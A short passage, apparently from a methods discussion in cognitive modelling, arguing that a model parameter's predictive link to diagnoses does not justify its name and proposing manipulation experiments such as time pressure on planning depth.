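Of the three kinds of evidence, agreement with an outside measure is the least likely to result from how the model was built, so the grocery study's diagnoses are the most persuasive. But predicting diagnoses shows only that the parameters carry information about the person. The 768 numbers from BERT predicted the diagnoses about as well, and no one would claim that any one of those numbers measures sensitivity to value. To justify a parameter's name, an investigator has to change the thing it is named after and check whether the estimate changes with it.

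Kim and colleagues suggest such an experiment for their model. Time pressure is known to make people plan less far ahead, so the same person's fitted depth should be smaller when they are hurried. An equivalent experiment for the dementia data would tell clinicians how informative a scan really is and check whether those with a low $\beta$ start ordering fewer scans.
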